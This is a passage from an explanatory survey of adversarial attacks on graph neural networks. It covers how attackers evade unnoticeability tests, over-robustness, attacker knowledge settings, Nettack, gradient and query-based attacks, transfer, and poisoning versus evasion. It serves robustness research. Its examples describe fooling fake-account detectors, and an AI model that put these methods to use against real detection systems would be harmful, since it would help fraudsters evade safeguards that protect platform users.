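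The attack still succeeded with both tests in place. Without them, Λ kept growing as the attack made more changes, and the attack chose odd words. It added "david" to papers on neural networks, although no paper in that class contained the word. With the tests, it favoured words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which already appeared in 25 and 28 papers in the class.

These words are less conspicuous, but probabilistic models are another class in the data, so a paper on neural networks that gains several of these words may really have moved closer to that class. The test makes a change harder to notice but doesn't show that the correct answer is the same.

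### The same degrees in a different graph

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch et al.) raises a similar objection to the degree test. Replacing two edges, i–j and u–v, with i–v and u–j leaves every node's degree unchanged, so the degree distribution also stays the same. Repeating this with random pairs of edges can rewire the whole graph.

In the five-account network, where accounts 4 and 5 are fake, an attacker could replace the friendships 1–2 and 4–5 with 1–5 and 2–4. The degrees are still 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and Λ is 0. But only two of the five friendships now join accounts of the same class, down from four, and account 5's only friend is now a genuine user.

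Each swap takes four flips, so the budget still limits the damage. A budget of 5 per cent on Cora allows 65 swaps, enough to replace one neighbour at up to 260 nodes. The objection to the degree test is that it doesn't limit these swaps any further. Gosch and colleagues also point out that the test requires the network to follow a power law, and not every real network does.

Another proposed measure, degree assortativity, describes whether nodes tend to link to others of similar degree. It has the same weakness, because an attacker can leave it unchanged by choosing pairs of edges whose ends have matching degrees. Gosch and colleagues also note that effective attacks in earlier work changed it by only a few per cent, and by less than 1 per cent on Cora.

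### Tests based on homophily

Since the swaps reduce homophily, one remedy is to limit how much it may fall. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) measures homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, and caps the decrease. The swap above would lower this share from 80 to 40 per cent. However, calculating the share requires every node's class, and the paper has to use a model's predictions for the test nodes, so errors in those predictions make the measured homophily wrong too.

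*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) compares nodes' features instead of their classes. For each node, it adds up the neighbours' features, weighted by degree, and measures the cosine similarity between the result and the node's own features. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

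Suppose a paper contains the first two of three words, written (1, 1, 0), and its neighbours are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). If all the neighbours have the same degree, the sum is proportional to (2, 1, 0) and the similarity is 0.95. Adding a neighbour with only the third word, (0, 0, 1), lowers the similarity to 0.87. Adding instead a neighbour from another class that contains the first two words raises it to 0.98. An attacker can therefore pass this test by linking the target to nodes of the wrong class with similar features, and a large graph usually has enough such nodes.

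The paper's test was designed for injected nodes and suits them better than edge flips. Gosch and colleagues report that, in the paper, injected nodes produced an unusual group of nodes with low similarity, while edge flips barely altered the similarity distribution. The paper also found that homophily is harder to enforce as a fixed limit than the degree distribution, so its attack adds a homophily penalty to the objective. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) found this penalty less effective when features are discrete, as words are, probably because the method depends on a surrogate model's gradients.

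Large changes can also pass simple checks. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) attacked two datasets for whole-graph classification with budgets of 5 and 25 per cent. Even at 25 per cent, every attacked graph had a homophily score at least as high as the lowest in the training data, so a simple homophily threshold would not have caught any of them.

### Getting around the tests

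In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to evade four such tests. Two compare degree distributions, one compares homophily, and one compares clustering, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. The attacker used a gradient method to find four times as many harmful edges as the budget allowed, then chose the ones that kept the test score lowest.

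On Cora, this lowered the scores by 64 to 100 per cent. The attack's effect on the model's accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and in two cases it rose slightly. The tests therefore hardly restrict an attacker who knows about them.

Jo and colleagues also found that such an attacker could add more than 10 per cent of the original number of edges before any of the four tests raised an alarm. On Cora that is over 500 edges, about twice the usual 5 per cent budget. But the tests used the ordinary 5 per cent significance level. Zügner and colleagues' stricter limit of 0.004 would raise an alarm sooner, because it is nearly a thousand times lower than the ordinary limit of 3.84.

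### A reference classifier

Gosch and colleagues dealt with the correct answer directly. Let f be the model under attack. They add a reference classifier g, whose answer counts as correct for any graph, changed or not. For a node v, a changed graph G′ is an adversarial example if

- f(G) = g(G), so the model was right before the attack,
- g(G′) = g(G), so the correct answer has not changed, and
- f(G′) ≠ g(G), so the model has changed its answer.

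The usual definition simply assumes the second condition for every graph in the perturbation set. Writing it out reveals a different kind of error, in which the correct answer changes and the model's answer does not. Gosch and colleagues call this an over-robust example. Its conditions are f(G) = g(G), g(G′) ≠ g(G) and f(G′) = g(G). With two classes, and a model that starts out right, there are four possible outcomes:

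| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model keeps its answer** | Right | Over-robust example |
| **Model changes its answer** | Adversarial example | Right |

A detector that labels every account "fake" shows why both errors matter. No attack can change its answer, so it has no adversarial examples and looks perfectly robust. But it is over-robust at every fake account that an attacker could change enough to make "genuine" correct.

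The definitions also bear on whether a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. If g is the best possible classifier, it makes neither kind of error. Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a node newly added to a labelled graph, searching for a classifier that is both accurate and robust in this sense leads to a best possible classifier, if the models considered include one. They leave open whether common GNNs include such a classifier.

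### Graphs with a known best answer

For a real network, nobody has a perfect reference classifier. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a recipe of random draws that is simple enough for them to calculate the best possible classifier exactly. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give each node one of two classes with equal probability.
2. Draw its 21 features from a bell-shaped distribution centred on a different point for each class.
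3. Connect each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63 per cent if they have the same class and 0.15 per cent if they do not.

With 1,000 nodes, this gives each node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, almost the same as in Cora. K, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, determines how informative the features are. At K = 1, the best classifier is right 68.4 per cent of the time from features alone and 91.7 per cent with the edges. At K = 5, it is right 99.3 per cent of the time from features alone, so the edges can add little.

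The best classifier picks the class that is more likely given the features and edges. Each edge to a node of one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2. Consider a node with three edges to its own class and one to the other, and ignore its features and absent edges for the moment. The odds in favour of its own class are 4.2³ / 4.2, or about 17.6 to 1. An attacker now adds edges to nodes of the other class:

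| Other-class edges added | Odds for the original class | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 4.2 | 19% |

After three additions, the other class is more likely, so the best classifier changes its answer. A model that also changes its answer is correct by this standard.

Removing an edge between a node and another member of its class has the same effect on the odds as adding an edge to a member of the other class. Gosch and colleagues prove that these two kinds of change alter the best classifier's answer in the fewest steps. The absent edges nearly cancel out when the classes are equally large, because the node is unconnected to almost all the nodes in both.

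A node's features can delay the change in the correct answer. At K = 1, a typical node's features multiply the odds for its own class by about 1.65, which is roughly the effect of a third of an edge. At K = 3, they multiply the odds by about 90, which is slightly more than the effect of three edges.

### How often the correct class changes

To measure this over many nodes, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs for each K and added 1,000 new nodes to each graph, one at a time. They linked each new node to a set number of nodes from the other class and checked whether this changed the best classifier's answer. The table gives the percentage of new nodes for which the answer changed.

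| Edges added | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Equal to the degree | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At K = 1, a single edge changes the correct class of about one node in eleven, and the budget in the last row, taken from the 2018 experiments of Zügner and colleagues, is large enough to change it for almost every node.

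The figures describe the worst graph in each perturbation set, and the correct class may stay the same in most of the other graphs. But published attacks can also choose graphs in which the correct class has changed. Nettack, the attack from the 2018 study, changed the correct class of 90.1 per cent of nodes at K = 1 when it used its full budget of degree plus two against a model that ignores edges.

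### What "correct" means here

The recipe draws a node's class before its edges, so adding edges later does not alter that class. The added edges do change which class is most likely given the evidence. Gosch and colleagues treat the most likely class as the correct answer, which is reasonable if the changed graph is all anyone knows about the node.

The reference classifier is the wrong standard for some attacks. A fake account that befriends genuine users is still fake, so a detector that continues to flag it is correct, even though the reference classifier would now label the account genuine because of its new friends. The reference classifier is the best possible only for graphs that come from the recipe, without an attacker who picks edges to mislead it.

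The standard fits other cases well, such as Gosch and colleagues' example of an attacker who takes over a genuine account and uses it for malicious activity. The account's correct label has changed from genuine to malicious, and its new connections are evidence of this. A detector that still labels it genuine is over-robust, which helps the attacker. Whether the correct label can change along with the edges depends on the application, so a threat model for graphs should specify it.

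### How much robustness goes too far

Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of a GNN's apparent robustness is over-robustness. They count how many flips a prediction withstands and how many of those flips leave the correct answer unchanged, each relative to the node's degree. Suppose a node has four edges and a budget of four flips, and the correct class changes at the third flip, but the model keeps its answer through all four. The first two flips count as useful robustness and the last two as over-robustness, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness. The reported figures compare averages over all test nodes.

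One of their attacks links the target to the nodes from the other class whose features are most like its own. This changes the correct answer as fast as linking it to any other nodes from that class, but it is a weak way to fool a GCN. The GCN averages the neighbours' features without using their classes, so a neighbour with features similar to the target's barely changes the average.

At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3 per cent of the GCN's measured robustness against this attack was over-robustness. This is close to the limit of 35.6 per cent, which is the figure for a model that ignores edges and so never changes its answer under such an attack.

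Under Nettack, which looks for the edges that do most damage to a GCN-like model, the GCN's over-robustness was 11.4 per cent. Under GR-BCD, which uses the gradients of the model under attack, it was 7.6 per cent. Over-robustness is lower under strong attacks because they usually change the model's answer before the correct answer changes. These percentages are shares of the robustness measured in each experiment, so 30.3 per cent does not mean that the GCN was over-robust at that share of the nodes.

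Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack without the degree test on these synthetic graphs, because their degrees do not follow a power law. They then repeated the experiment on a second kind of synthetic graph, in which new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours and the degrees do follow a power law. On these graphs, Nettack produced almost the same over-robustness with the test as without it.

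Using the known labels through label propagation helped more. This method spreads the labels along the edges, so a node surrounded by one class tends to receive that class. A GCN normally uses labels only during training. Adding label propagation to the GCN's output at K = 0.5 reduced over-robustness from 30.3 to 20.9 per cent under the weak attack, and from 11.4 to 3.6 per cent under Nettack. It also raised accuracy on unchanged graphs from 71.5 to 86.1 per cent.

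### Do the results carry over to real graphs?

The main weakness of these experiments is that the graphs are synthetic. They match Cora in the average number of neighbours of each kind, but they have two classes instead of seven and 21 simple features instead of 1,433 words. The results depend strongly on K, as the table shows, and nobody knows which K, if any, corresponds to a real citation network. If a paper's words settle its topic, a few extra citations should not change the correct answer.

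The evidence from real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked nodes to more and more papers of another class until a GCN changed its prediction. For half of the nodes with a single edge, the prediction stayed the same after more than ten such links. On the synthetic graphs, ten links would shift the odds by a factor of about 1.7 million. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the predictions that took the most links to change are over-robust, but without a reference classifier they cannot rule out that the words in the papers justify those predictions.

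Label propagation again made these predictions easier to change, and accuracy fell only from 87.1 to 86.7 per cent. This fits the suspicion, since the GCN's extra resistance to change had not made it noticeably more accurate.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. Under strong attacks such as Nettack and GR-BCD, Gosch and colleagues found nearly the same ranking of models whether or not they corrected for changes in the correct answer. Only models with very similar scores switched places. Under a weak attack that adds random edges to the other class, the ranking could change completely. For low K, label propagation on its own ranked as the least robust method by the usual measure but the most robust after the correction. A published ranking is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from a strong attack, even when some of the attacked nodes have changed class.

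Jo and colleagues object that the approach is hard to extend to real graphs, and return to what an observer would notice. They train a model to score how plausible each edge is, using the edges of the attacked graph as examples of real edges and random unlinked pairs of nodes as examples of false ones. During training, they set aside the lowest-scoring edges, which the attacker may have added. An attack counts as noticeable if its edges tend to score lower than the original ones.

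On Cora, when a gradient-based attack added 10 per cent more edges, the new measure scored an attacker's edge lower than an original edge in about 87 per cent of comparisons, against 74 per cent for a scorer based on degrees. The measure also changed when the attacker had added only 2 per cent, and it was harder to evade than the four older tests. Defenders can use it to find suspicious edges, and removing those edges before training made several GNNs more accurate. But the score does not show whether the correct class has changed, because a suspicious edge can leave the class the same and three ordinary-looking edges can be enough to change it.

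The 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still defines the permitted graphs by limiting the size of the change.

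## What does the attacker know, and how is that used to choose edges?

An attacker limited to five flips still has to choose which five to make. Choosing well requires information, which Günnemann divides into knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data. Knowledge of the model can include its architecture, weights and outputs, and any defence it uses. Knowledge of the data can include edges, node features and labels.

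An attacker may know only the model or only the graph. A former employee of a social network may know exactly how its fake-account detector works but have no copy of the friendship graph. With citation networks, the data are often public but the model is not.

### Why knowledge of the data matters more on a graph

Someone attacking an image classifier has the photograph, which is the model's whole input, even if the model itself is secret. A graph model's input for each prediction includes the rest of the graph, and the attacker may never have seen most of it.

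If every account in a social network has 4 friends and the friendships form no short loops, a two-layer GCN's prediction for one account depends on the features of 17 accounts: the account itself, its 4 friends and their 12 other friends. It also depends on 52 friendships, because the degree weighting uses the number of friends each of those 12 accounts has. The account's owner may be able to see only 4 of the 52 friendships.

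Adding an edge takes even more knowledge. The most damaging account to befriend could be anywhere in the network, so an attacker who cannot see the features and degrees of distant accounts has to guess. An attacker who wants to train a surrogate model also needs labeled examples.

### What "grey-box" and "black-box" mean

Papers mostly use "white-box" in the same way. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses it for an attacker with perfect knowledge of the graph, the model and the labels. Papers use "grey-box" and "black-box" less consistently.

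Ngo and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who has the training data and labels and can train a surrogate model, and a black-box attacker as one who lacks both the model's parameters and the labels. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, instead define a grey-box attacker as one who knows part of the model's parameters and structure. They cite Nettack (2018) among the white-box and grey-box attacks, although it uses none of the target model's parameters.

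"Black-box" covers an even wider range. *Blackknife* uses it for an attacker who never queries the model but knows the labels of a batch of target nodes. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), which studies attacks that inject nodes with text, calls its setting "strict black-box", but the attacker has the true labels of some test nodes and trains a surrogate on them. In *PEANUT*, a "restricted black-box" attacker uses the model's final values for each node.

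| Name in the source | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including gradients | All edges, features and labels | Geisler and colleagues |
| Grey-box | None, but the attacker trains a surrogate | The training data and labels | Ngo and colleagues |
| Black-box | None, but the attacker trains a surrogate | Edges one step from the targets, permitted features, and the targets' labels | *Blackknife* |
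| Strict black-box | None, but the attacker trains a surrogate | True labels of a small set of test nodes | *Navigating the Black Box* |
| Black-box | Class scores for any changed graph the attacker submits | The target's own neighbours | Wang and colleagues |

Two attackers in the table are both called simply "black-box", but their knowledge is almost opposite. One has labels but cannot see the model's outputs, and the other can see the outputs but knows very little of the graph. Two results for "black-box attacks" may therefore share only the assumption that the attacker lacks the weights.

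### The size of the search

The version of Cora-ML that Zügner and colleagues attacked has 2,810 nodes, which form 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs. An attacker can choose five of these pairs to flip in about 8 × 10³⁰ ways. Testing them all at a billion sets per second, far faster than any GNN can run, would take about 250 trillion years.

Every flip in a direct attack must involve the target, which leaves only 2,809 node pairs and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ sets of five. At the same impossible speed, searching them all would still take 17 days per target.

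Attackers therefore give each flip a score and build a set from the flips that score well. What they know determines how they can calculate the scores.

### With full knowledge: edges between 0 and 1

An attacker who has the model can use gradients, as in attacks on images, if flips can happen partway, as they can in PR-BCD and LR-BCD. If pᵢⱼ is the strength of a flip, from 0 to 1, the changed entry of the adjacency matrix is

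A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼ if the edge is absent, and Aᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ if it is present.

In the earlier example of plain averaging, the target's number and those of its three friends added up to 1.4, for an average of 0.35. Adding a friendship of strength p with an account at −2 changes the average to (1.4 − 2p) / (4 + p). The average falls smoothly as p rises, with a slope of −0.59 at p = 0. The attacker can calculate the slopes for many possible flips at once and raise the strength of those that look most useful.

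The slope describes only the first small step of a change. Here it predicts a fall of 0.59, but adding the whole friendship lowers the average by only 0.47. Such errors can lead the attacker to choose the wrong flip. Suppose the most useful new friend available is at −0.5 instead of −2. The slope is −0.21 for adding this friend and −0.16 for removing the existing friend at 1, so the addition looks better. But the removal is better as a complete flip, because it lowers the average to 0.13, while the addition lowers it only to 0.18.

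Zügner and colleagues found the same problem on Cora-ML. The gradients often did not match the actual effects of changing entries in the adjacency matrix, and in some cases they even mispredicted whether a change would help the attacker.

PR-BCD, which Geisler and colleagues introduced, recalculates the gradient after every step, so it doesn't rely only on the initial gradient. It treats the strengths of the edge flips as probabilities, so strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 mean two flips on average. At the end, it draws complete flips at random with these probabilities, subject to the budget. A partial edge can fool the model when no complete edge would, so Geisler and colleagues recommend checking how much of the attack's effect disappears after the draw.

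Earlier gradient attacks also needed too much memory for large graphs, because they used a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. For Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, that table would take 24 terabytes, while a list of edges takes about 2.5 gigabytes. PR-BCD works with random blocks of pairs instead, so Geisler and colleagues could run whole-graph attacks on Products and single-node attacks on a graph with 111 million nodes. On OGB-arXiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers, training a GCN and attacking it for 500 rounds took less than two minutes in total.

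The attack could miss the best node pairs because it searches only a small block of them at a time. On Cora-ML, it still did about as well as an attack that searched all pairs at once, over a wide range of block sizes. On OGB-arXiv, the block size mattered more, although extra rounds improved the result.

### With the data alone: a surrogate and a greedy search

Nettack works without the model. The attacker has the graph, the features and some labels, and uses them to train a surrogate. Zügner and colleagues simplified the GCN by removing its ReLU step, which leaves

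Z′ = softmax( Â² X W ).

The two tables of weights merge into a single table W. Once the attacker has trained W, XW gives every node a fixed score for each class. The surrogate's prediction for the target is a sum of these scores, weighted by the target's row of Â². An edge flip changes only that row in the sum, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry without recalculating the whole matrix. The attacker can therefore calculate the exact effect of every complete flip on the surrogate's prediction.

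The five-account network shows how this works. Accounts 4 and 5 are fake, and account 4 is the target. Suppose that XW gives the accounts a "genuine" score minus a "fake" score of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The surrogate's result for account 4 is −0.15, which means "fake". A direct attack has four possible flips:

| Flip | New result for account 4 |
|---|---|
| Add a friendship with account 1 | −0.04 |
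| Add a friendship with account 2 | −0.05 |
| Remove the friendship with account 3 | −0.35 |
| Remove the friendship with account 5 | 0.01 |

Nettack would choose the last flip, which makes the surrogate classify account 4 as genuine. With a larger budget, it would update the graph, rescore the remaining flips and pick the next one. It also scores word changes with the same surrogate and makes whichever change helps the attack most.

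To choose five edge flips at one target in Cora-ML, this greedy search scores about 14,000 single flips instead of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ sets of five. It can miss a pair of flips that have little effect separately but a large effect together. It also finds the best next flip for the surrogate, which may not be the best one for the real model.

Exact scores gave Nettack an advantage over a simple gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, which Zügner and colleagues adapted to change whole edges. After the gradient attack, a GCN still classified 3 per cent of targets correctly on Cora-ML, 7 per cent on Citeseer and 41 per cent on PolBlogs, compared with 1, 2 and 6 per cent after Nettack. Geisler and colleagues later found that another gradient method, PR-BCD, was slightly stronger than Nettack on each architecture and budget they compared when given access to the model under attack.

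Some attackers can choose edges without even a surrogate model, because harmful edges follow patterns. According to Günnemann, Nettack tends to connect its target to nodes that have few edges, lie on the outskirts of the graph, and have different features from the target. In 2020, Zügner and others used such patterns to predict which edge flips would do damage on graphs the predictor had not seen. The predicted flips were often effective, but less so than Nettack's. Günnemann warns that the patterns come from Nettack alone and that other attacks may follow different ones.

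### Does an attack on one model work on another?

An attack that relies on a surrogate works only if it transfers, meaning that changes that fool the surrogate also fool the real model. Zügner and colleagues tested this on two models besides the GCN. The Column Network is another GNN, while DeepWalk learns from edges but not features and passes its results to a simple classifier. They used the same budget and retraining as in their GCN test, and the table again gives the percentage of targets each model still classified correctly.

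| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column Network, no attack | 84 | 76 | 92 |
| Column Network, random edges at the target | 52 | 52 | 56 |
| Column Network, direct Nettack attack | 17 | 20 | 47 |
| DeepWalk, no attack | 82 | 71 | 63 |
| DeepWalk, random edges at the target | 46 | 38 | 30 |
| DeepWalk, direct Nettack attack | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The attack transferred almost perfectly to DeepWalk, although DeepWalk works quite differently from the surrogate. It transferred less well to the Column Network, where on PolBlogs it did only slightly better than random edges to nodes of other classes. Influencer attacks were less reliable. They reduced DeepWalk's figure on Cora-ML to 59 per cent, but on PolBlogs they helped the model, raising its figure from 63 to 91 per cent.

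Whole-graph attacks also transfer, with some loss. Geisler and colleagues used PR-BCD to compute changes to 10 per cent of Cora-ML's edges against a GCN. These changes reduced the accuracy of GCNs from 82.7 to 64.5 per cent. They reduced the accuracy of PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated message passing with a single weighted sum over important nodes, from 82.6 to 70.0 per cent. It is unclear from these figures whether PPRGo is more robust or the changes are less suited to attacking it.

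Geisler and colleagues measured what an attacker gains from having the real model by comparing PR-BCD, which uses it, with SGA, which uses a linear surrogate like Nettack's. On OGB-arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree and a fixed, trained model, PR-BCD fooled a GCN for 92 per cent of targets and SGA for 58 per cent. When the model under attack was linear, like SGA's surrogate, the figures were 91 and 83 per cent. The smaller gap suggests that much of SGA's disadvantage against the GCN came from the mismatch between surrogate and model, and the rest from a weaker search. Having the real model helped much less when the budget equalled the target's degree, with PR-BCD fooling the GCN for 100 per cent of targets and SGA for 98 per cent.

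The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues takes the knowledge of the model away. Each attack keeps the same surrogate whatever model it faces, because a real attacker may not know the architecture. PR-BCD uses a GCN as its surrogate. The benchmark also includes a simple baseline, L1D-RND, which picks edges by the nodes' degrees and features and needs no surrogate. On OGB-arXiv, five flips per target after training made the models misclassify these percentages of the targets:

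| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 37 | 35 |
| PR-BCD with a GCN surrogate | 39 | 28 |
| SGA with a linear surrogate | 59 | 71 |

PR-BCD did no better than the simple baseline on GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines neighbours' values differently. SGA was the strongest attack on both models, which reverses the order Geisler and colleagues found when the attacker had full knowledge. The two studies also differ in other ways. Ngo and colleagues chose some of the best-connected nodes as ten of their 50 targets, and five flips are a tiny share of such a node's edges. The reversal is still a reason not to assume that the best attack on a known model is also the best on an unknown one.

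Similarity between the surrogate and the attacked model also doesn't fully explain how well an attack works. SGA's linear surrogate resembles a GCN more than it resembles GraphSAGE, but the attack worked better on GraphSAGE.

### With outputs alone: learning from queries

An attacker with no surrogate may still be able to query the model. Wang and colleagues point out that companies often offer a model through an interface that returns only predictions. Their attacker controls the target node and knows its neighbours. It can submit changes to the target's edges and see the resulting class scores.

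They treat the attack as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns which options pay best by trying them. Each option here is a set of flips at the target. The attack works as follows:

1. Keep a list with one value for each node in the graph. The value shows how promising it looks to flip the edge between that node and the target. All the values start at zero.
2. Add a small random amount to each value.
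3. Turn the highest values, up to the permitted number of edges, into flips and submit the result to the model.
4. Compute a loss from the class scores, which is the score of the target's true class minus the highest score of any other class.
5. Adjust each value in proportion to the loss and to the random amount it received. If the model still gave the right answer, the loss is positive, and values that had gone up come down.
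6. Bring the values back within the limits on edges and cost, and repeat.

One query gives little information about any single edge, but averaged over many random directions, the adjustments approximate the gradient that the attacker cannot see. The bandit method needs one query per step, while an older method that estimates the gradient by testing every entry separately would need 5,416 on Cora.

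Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed against a GCN and a linear version of it. For each model, they targeted 100 nodes that it classified correctly. The attacker could flip up to five edges and make 50 queries. Each edge had a random cost between 1 and 5, and the total cost was limited to 25, so the limit never ruled out any set of five edges. The attack fooled the models for more than 80 per cent of the targets, and in some cases more than 90 per cent. The next best method, which used reinforcement learning, reached at most 80 per cent and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for a similar success rate.

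The paper also proves that the attack's average shortfall per query, compared with the best fixed set of flips, is at most a constant times √N / T^(1/4), where N is the number of nodes and T the number of queries. For Cora and 50 queries, this expression is about 20, but two values of the loss can differ by at most 2, so the guarantee means little at this scale unless the constant is very small. The proof also assumes a convex loss, for which any local minimum is a global one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the real loss often isn't convex. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the attack than the theorem is.

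Two conditions limit what the result implies for a real platform. The attacker needs class scores to measure progress, because the predicted label doesn't change until the attack succeeds. The attacker must also be able to try out changes. Fifty queries with five flips each mean up to 250 trial flips, while the budget counts only the final five. This is not a problem if the attacker can submit hypothetical graphs, but if each query requires real friendships on a live network, the attacker may have to make and undo many of them where the platform can see.

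### Seeing part of the graph

Most experiments with surrogates let the attacker see the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with access to only part of Cora-ML. They started with the target's neighbours and expanded outwards until they reached a chosen share of the nodes. Nettack trained its surrogate and chose its changes using only this part. Zügner and colleagues then made the same changes in the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

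Direct attacks still did considerable damage when the attacker saw 10 per cent of the graph. Influencer attacks needed more changes to succeed, and the attacker had to see about 75 per cent of the graph. In both cases, an attacker who saw the whole graph needed the fewest changes.

The 10 per cent of nodes that the attacker saw, 281 in all, were the most useful ones to see. Because the average degree in this network is about 5.7, they would usually include every node within two steps of a typical target, as well as many candidates for new edges. An attacker who saw 281 nodes chosen at random would on average see fewer than one of the target's neighbours. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who can explore outwards from the target, such as a user who clicks through friends' profiles, better than one who has a random sample of the data.

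*Blackknife* restricts the attacker's view further, to edges one step from each target. Its surrogate learns from many targets together, which makes up for some of the missing structure. According to the paper, this reliance on many targets limits the attack when the attacker can observe only a few.

### Worst case or likely attacker?

Researchers disagree about which attacker to test against. Günnemann prefers an attacker with full knowledge for strong claims of robustness, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less. Geisler and colleagues add that these tests show how a model performs under the worst possible noise and whether a defence really works. Zügner and colleagues argue that full knowledge of the graph is a reasonable assumption for a worst case.

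Ngo and colleagues consider full access to parameters and labels a strong and often unrealistic assumption. They chose the grey-box setting to balance realism with the ability to find weaknesses. Wang and colleagues argue similarly for studying attackers who see only outputs.

The argument for assuming full knowledge is sound if the two attackers have the same goal, permitted changes, budget and timing, because the better informed attacker can then produce any graph that the less informed one could. But the argument concerns the true worst case, which published attacks only approximate. An attack using a surrogate model could, by luck, expose a weakness that a white-box attack missed. Günnemann notes that ruling this out requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction.

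A successful white-box attack shows that a harmful change exists within the perturbation set, but not that a fraudster without the model could find it. A successful attack with limited knowledge shows that such a fraudster could find one, and the result also applies to every attacker who knows at least as much. If a limited-knowledge attack fails, the cause may be a poor surrogate or too few queries, and a better informed attacker could still succeed.

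The disagreement also affects how much protection a defender can expect from keeping a model secret. Geisler and colleagues argue that their attacks are unlikely to be misused because they assume perfect knowledge. Günnemann concludes from the transfer results that attackers don't really need to know the model. For direct attacks on small citation networks, the evidence supports Günnemann, since a surrogate was enough to make a GCN misclassify about 99 per cent of the targets on Cora-ML. For influencer attacks and large graphs, where results varied much more between models, secrecy may give some protection, but a defender can't count on it because the attacker might find a better surrogate.

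## Does the attack come before or after training?

An attacker who trains a surrogate model must decide whether it stands for the model running now or one that the operator will train later on a graph containing the attacker's changes.

Evasion and poisoning attacks on photographs change different files. Changing a photograph submitted to a trained classifier cannot affect the classifier's weights, because that photograph is not in the training set. The same is true of rows in a loan table.

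On a graph, whether an attack comes before or after training depends on when the test nodes arrive. In transductive learning, the unlabelled test nodes and their edges are already in the graph during training. In a citation graph, for example, the prediction for a labelled paper depends on its neighbours, some of which are test papers. Changing a test paper's links before training can therefore change the model's weights, and so its predictions for other papers. In inductive learning, the test nodes join the graph only after training.

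Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural threat in transductive learning, because no new data arrive later for an attacker to change. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise associate poisoning with transductive learning and evasion with inductive learning.

An attacker who acts before training can also tamper with labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) sets separate budgets for label changes and edge changes.

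### One level or two

The attacker's optimisation problem can show the timing if it includes the model's weights θ and the training loss L:

| | After training (evasion) | Before training (poisoning) |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker picks G′ in Φ(G) to maximise | O( f(G′, θ*) ) | O( f(G′, θ*) ) |
| θ* is the θ that minimises | L( f(G, θ) ) | L( f(G′, θ) ) |

Evasion and poisoning attacks differ only in the graph in the last row. In an evasion attack, training uses the original graph G, so the weights stay fixed while the attacker searches. In a poisoning attack, training uses the changed graph G′, so each candidate graph has its own weights. Poisoning is therefore a two-level problem, with a training problem inside the attacker's problem.

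Solving it by brute force would be very slow. Even if each training run took only one second, testing every possible first edge flip on Cora-ML would take 46 days.

The attacker usually doesn't know the test labels either. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) describes the common solution of maximising the loss on the labelled training nodes instead, because a model that fails on its training nodes will probably fail on the test nodes too.

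### The same edge before and after training

Suppose six papers form a chain, each linked to the next. Papers 1 to 3 are about biology and papers 4 to 6 are about physics. Each paper's only feature is the share of its technical terms that come from physics. For papers 1 to 6, the shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

The model averages each paper's value with those of its neighbours and labels the paper "physics" if the average is above a cut-off. Only papers 1 and 6 have known topics, and training sets the cut-off halfway between their averages. The attacker may add or remove one link, and adds one between papers 1 and 5.

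| | Original graph | With the link between 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 (biology, labelled) | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Paper 2 (biology) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Paper 3 (biology) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Paper 4 (physics) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Paper 5 (physics) | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Paper 6 (physics, labelled) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cut-off if the model trains on this graph | 0.50 | 0.61 |

If the attacker adds the link after training, the cut-off stays at 0.50. Papers 4 and 5 both have 0.60, so the model still classifies them correctly and the attack fails.

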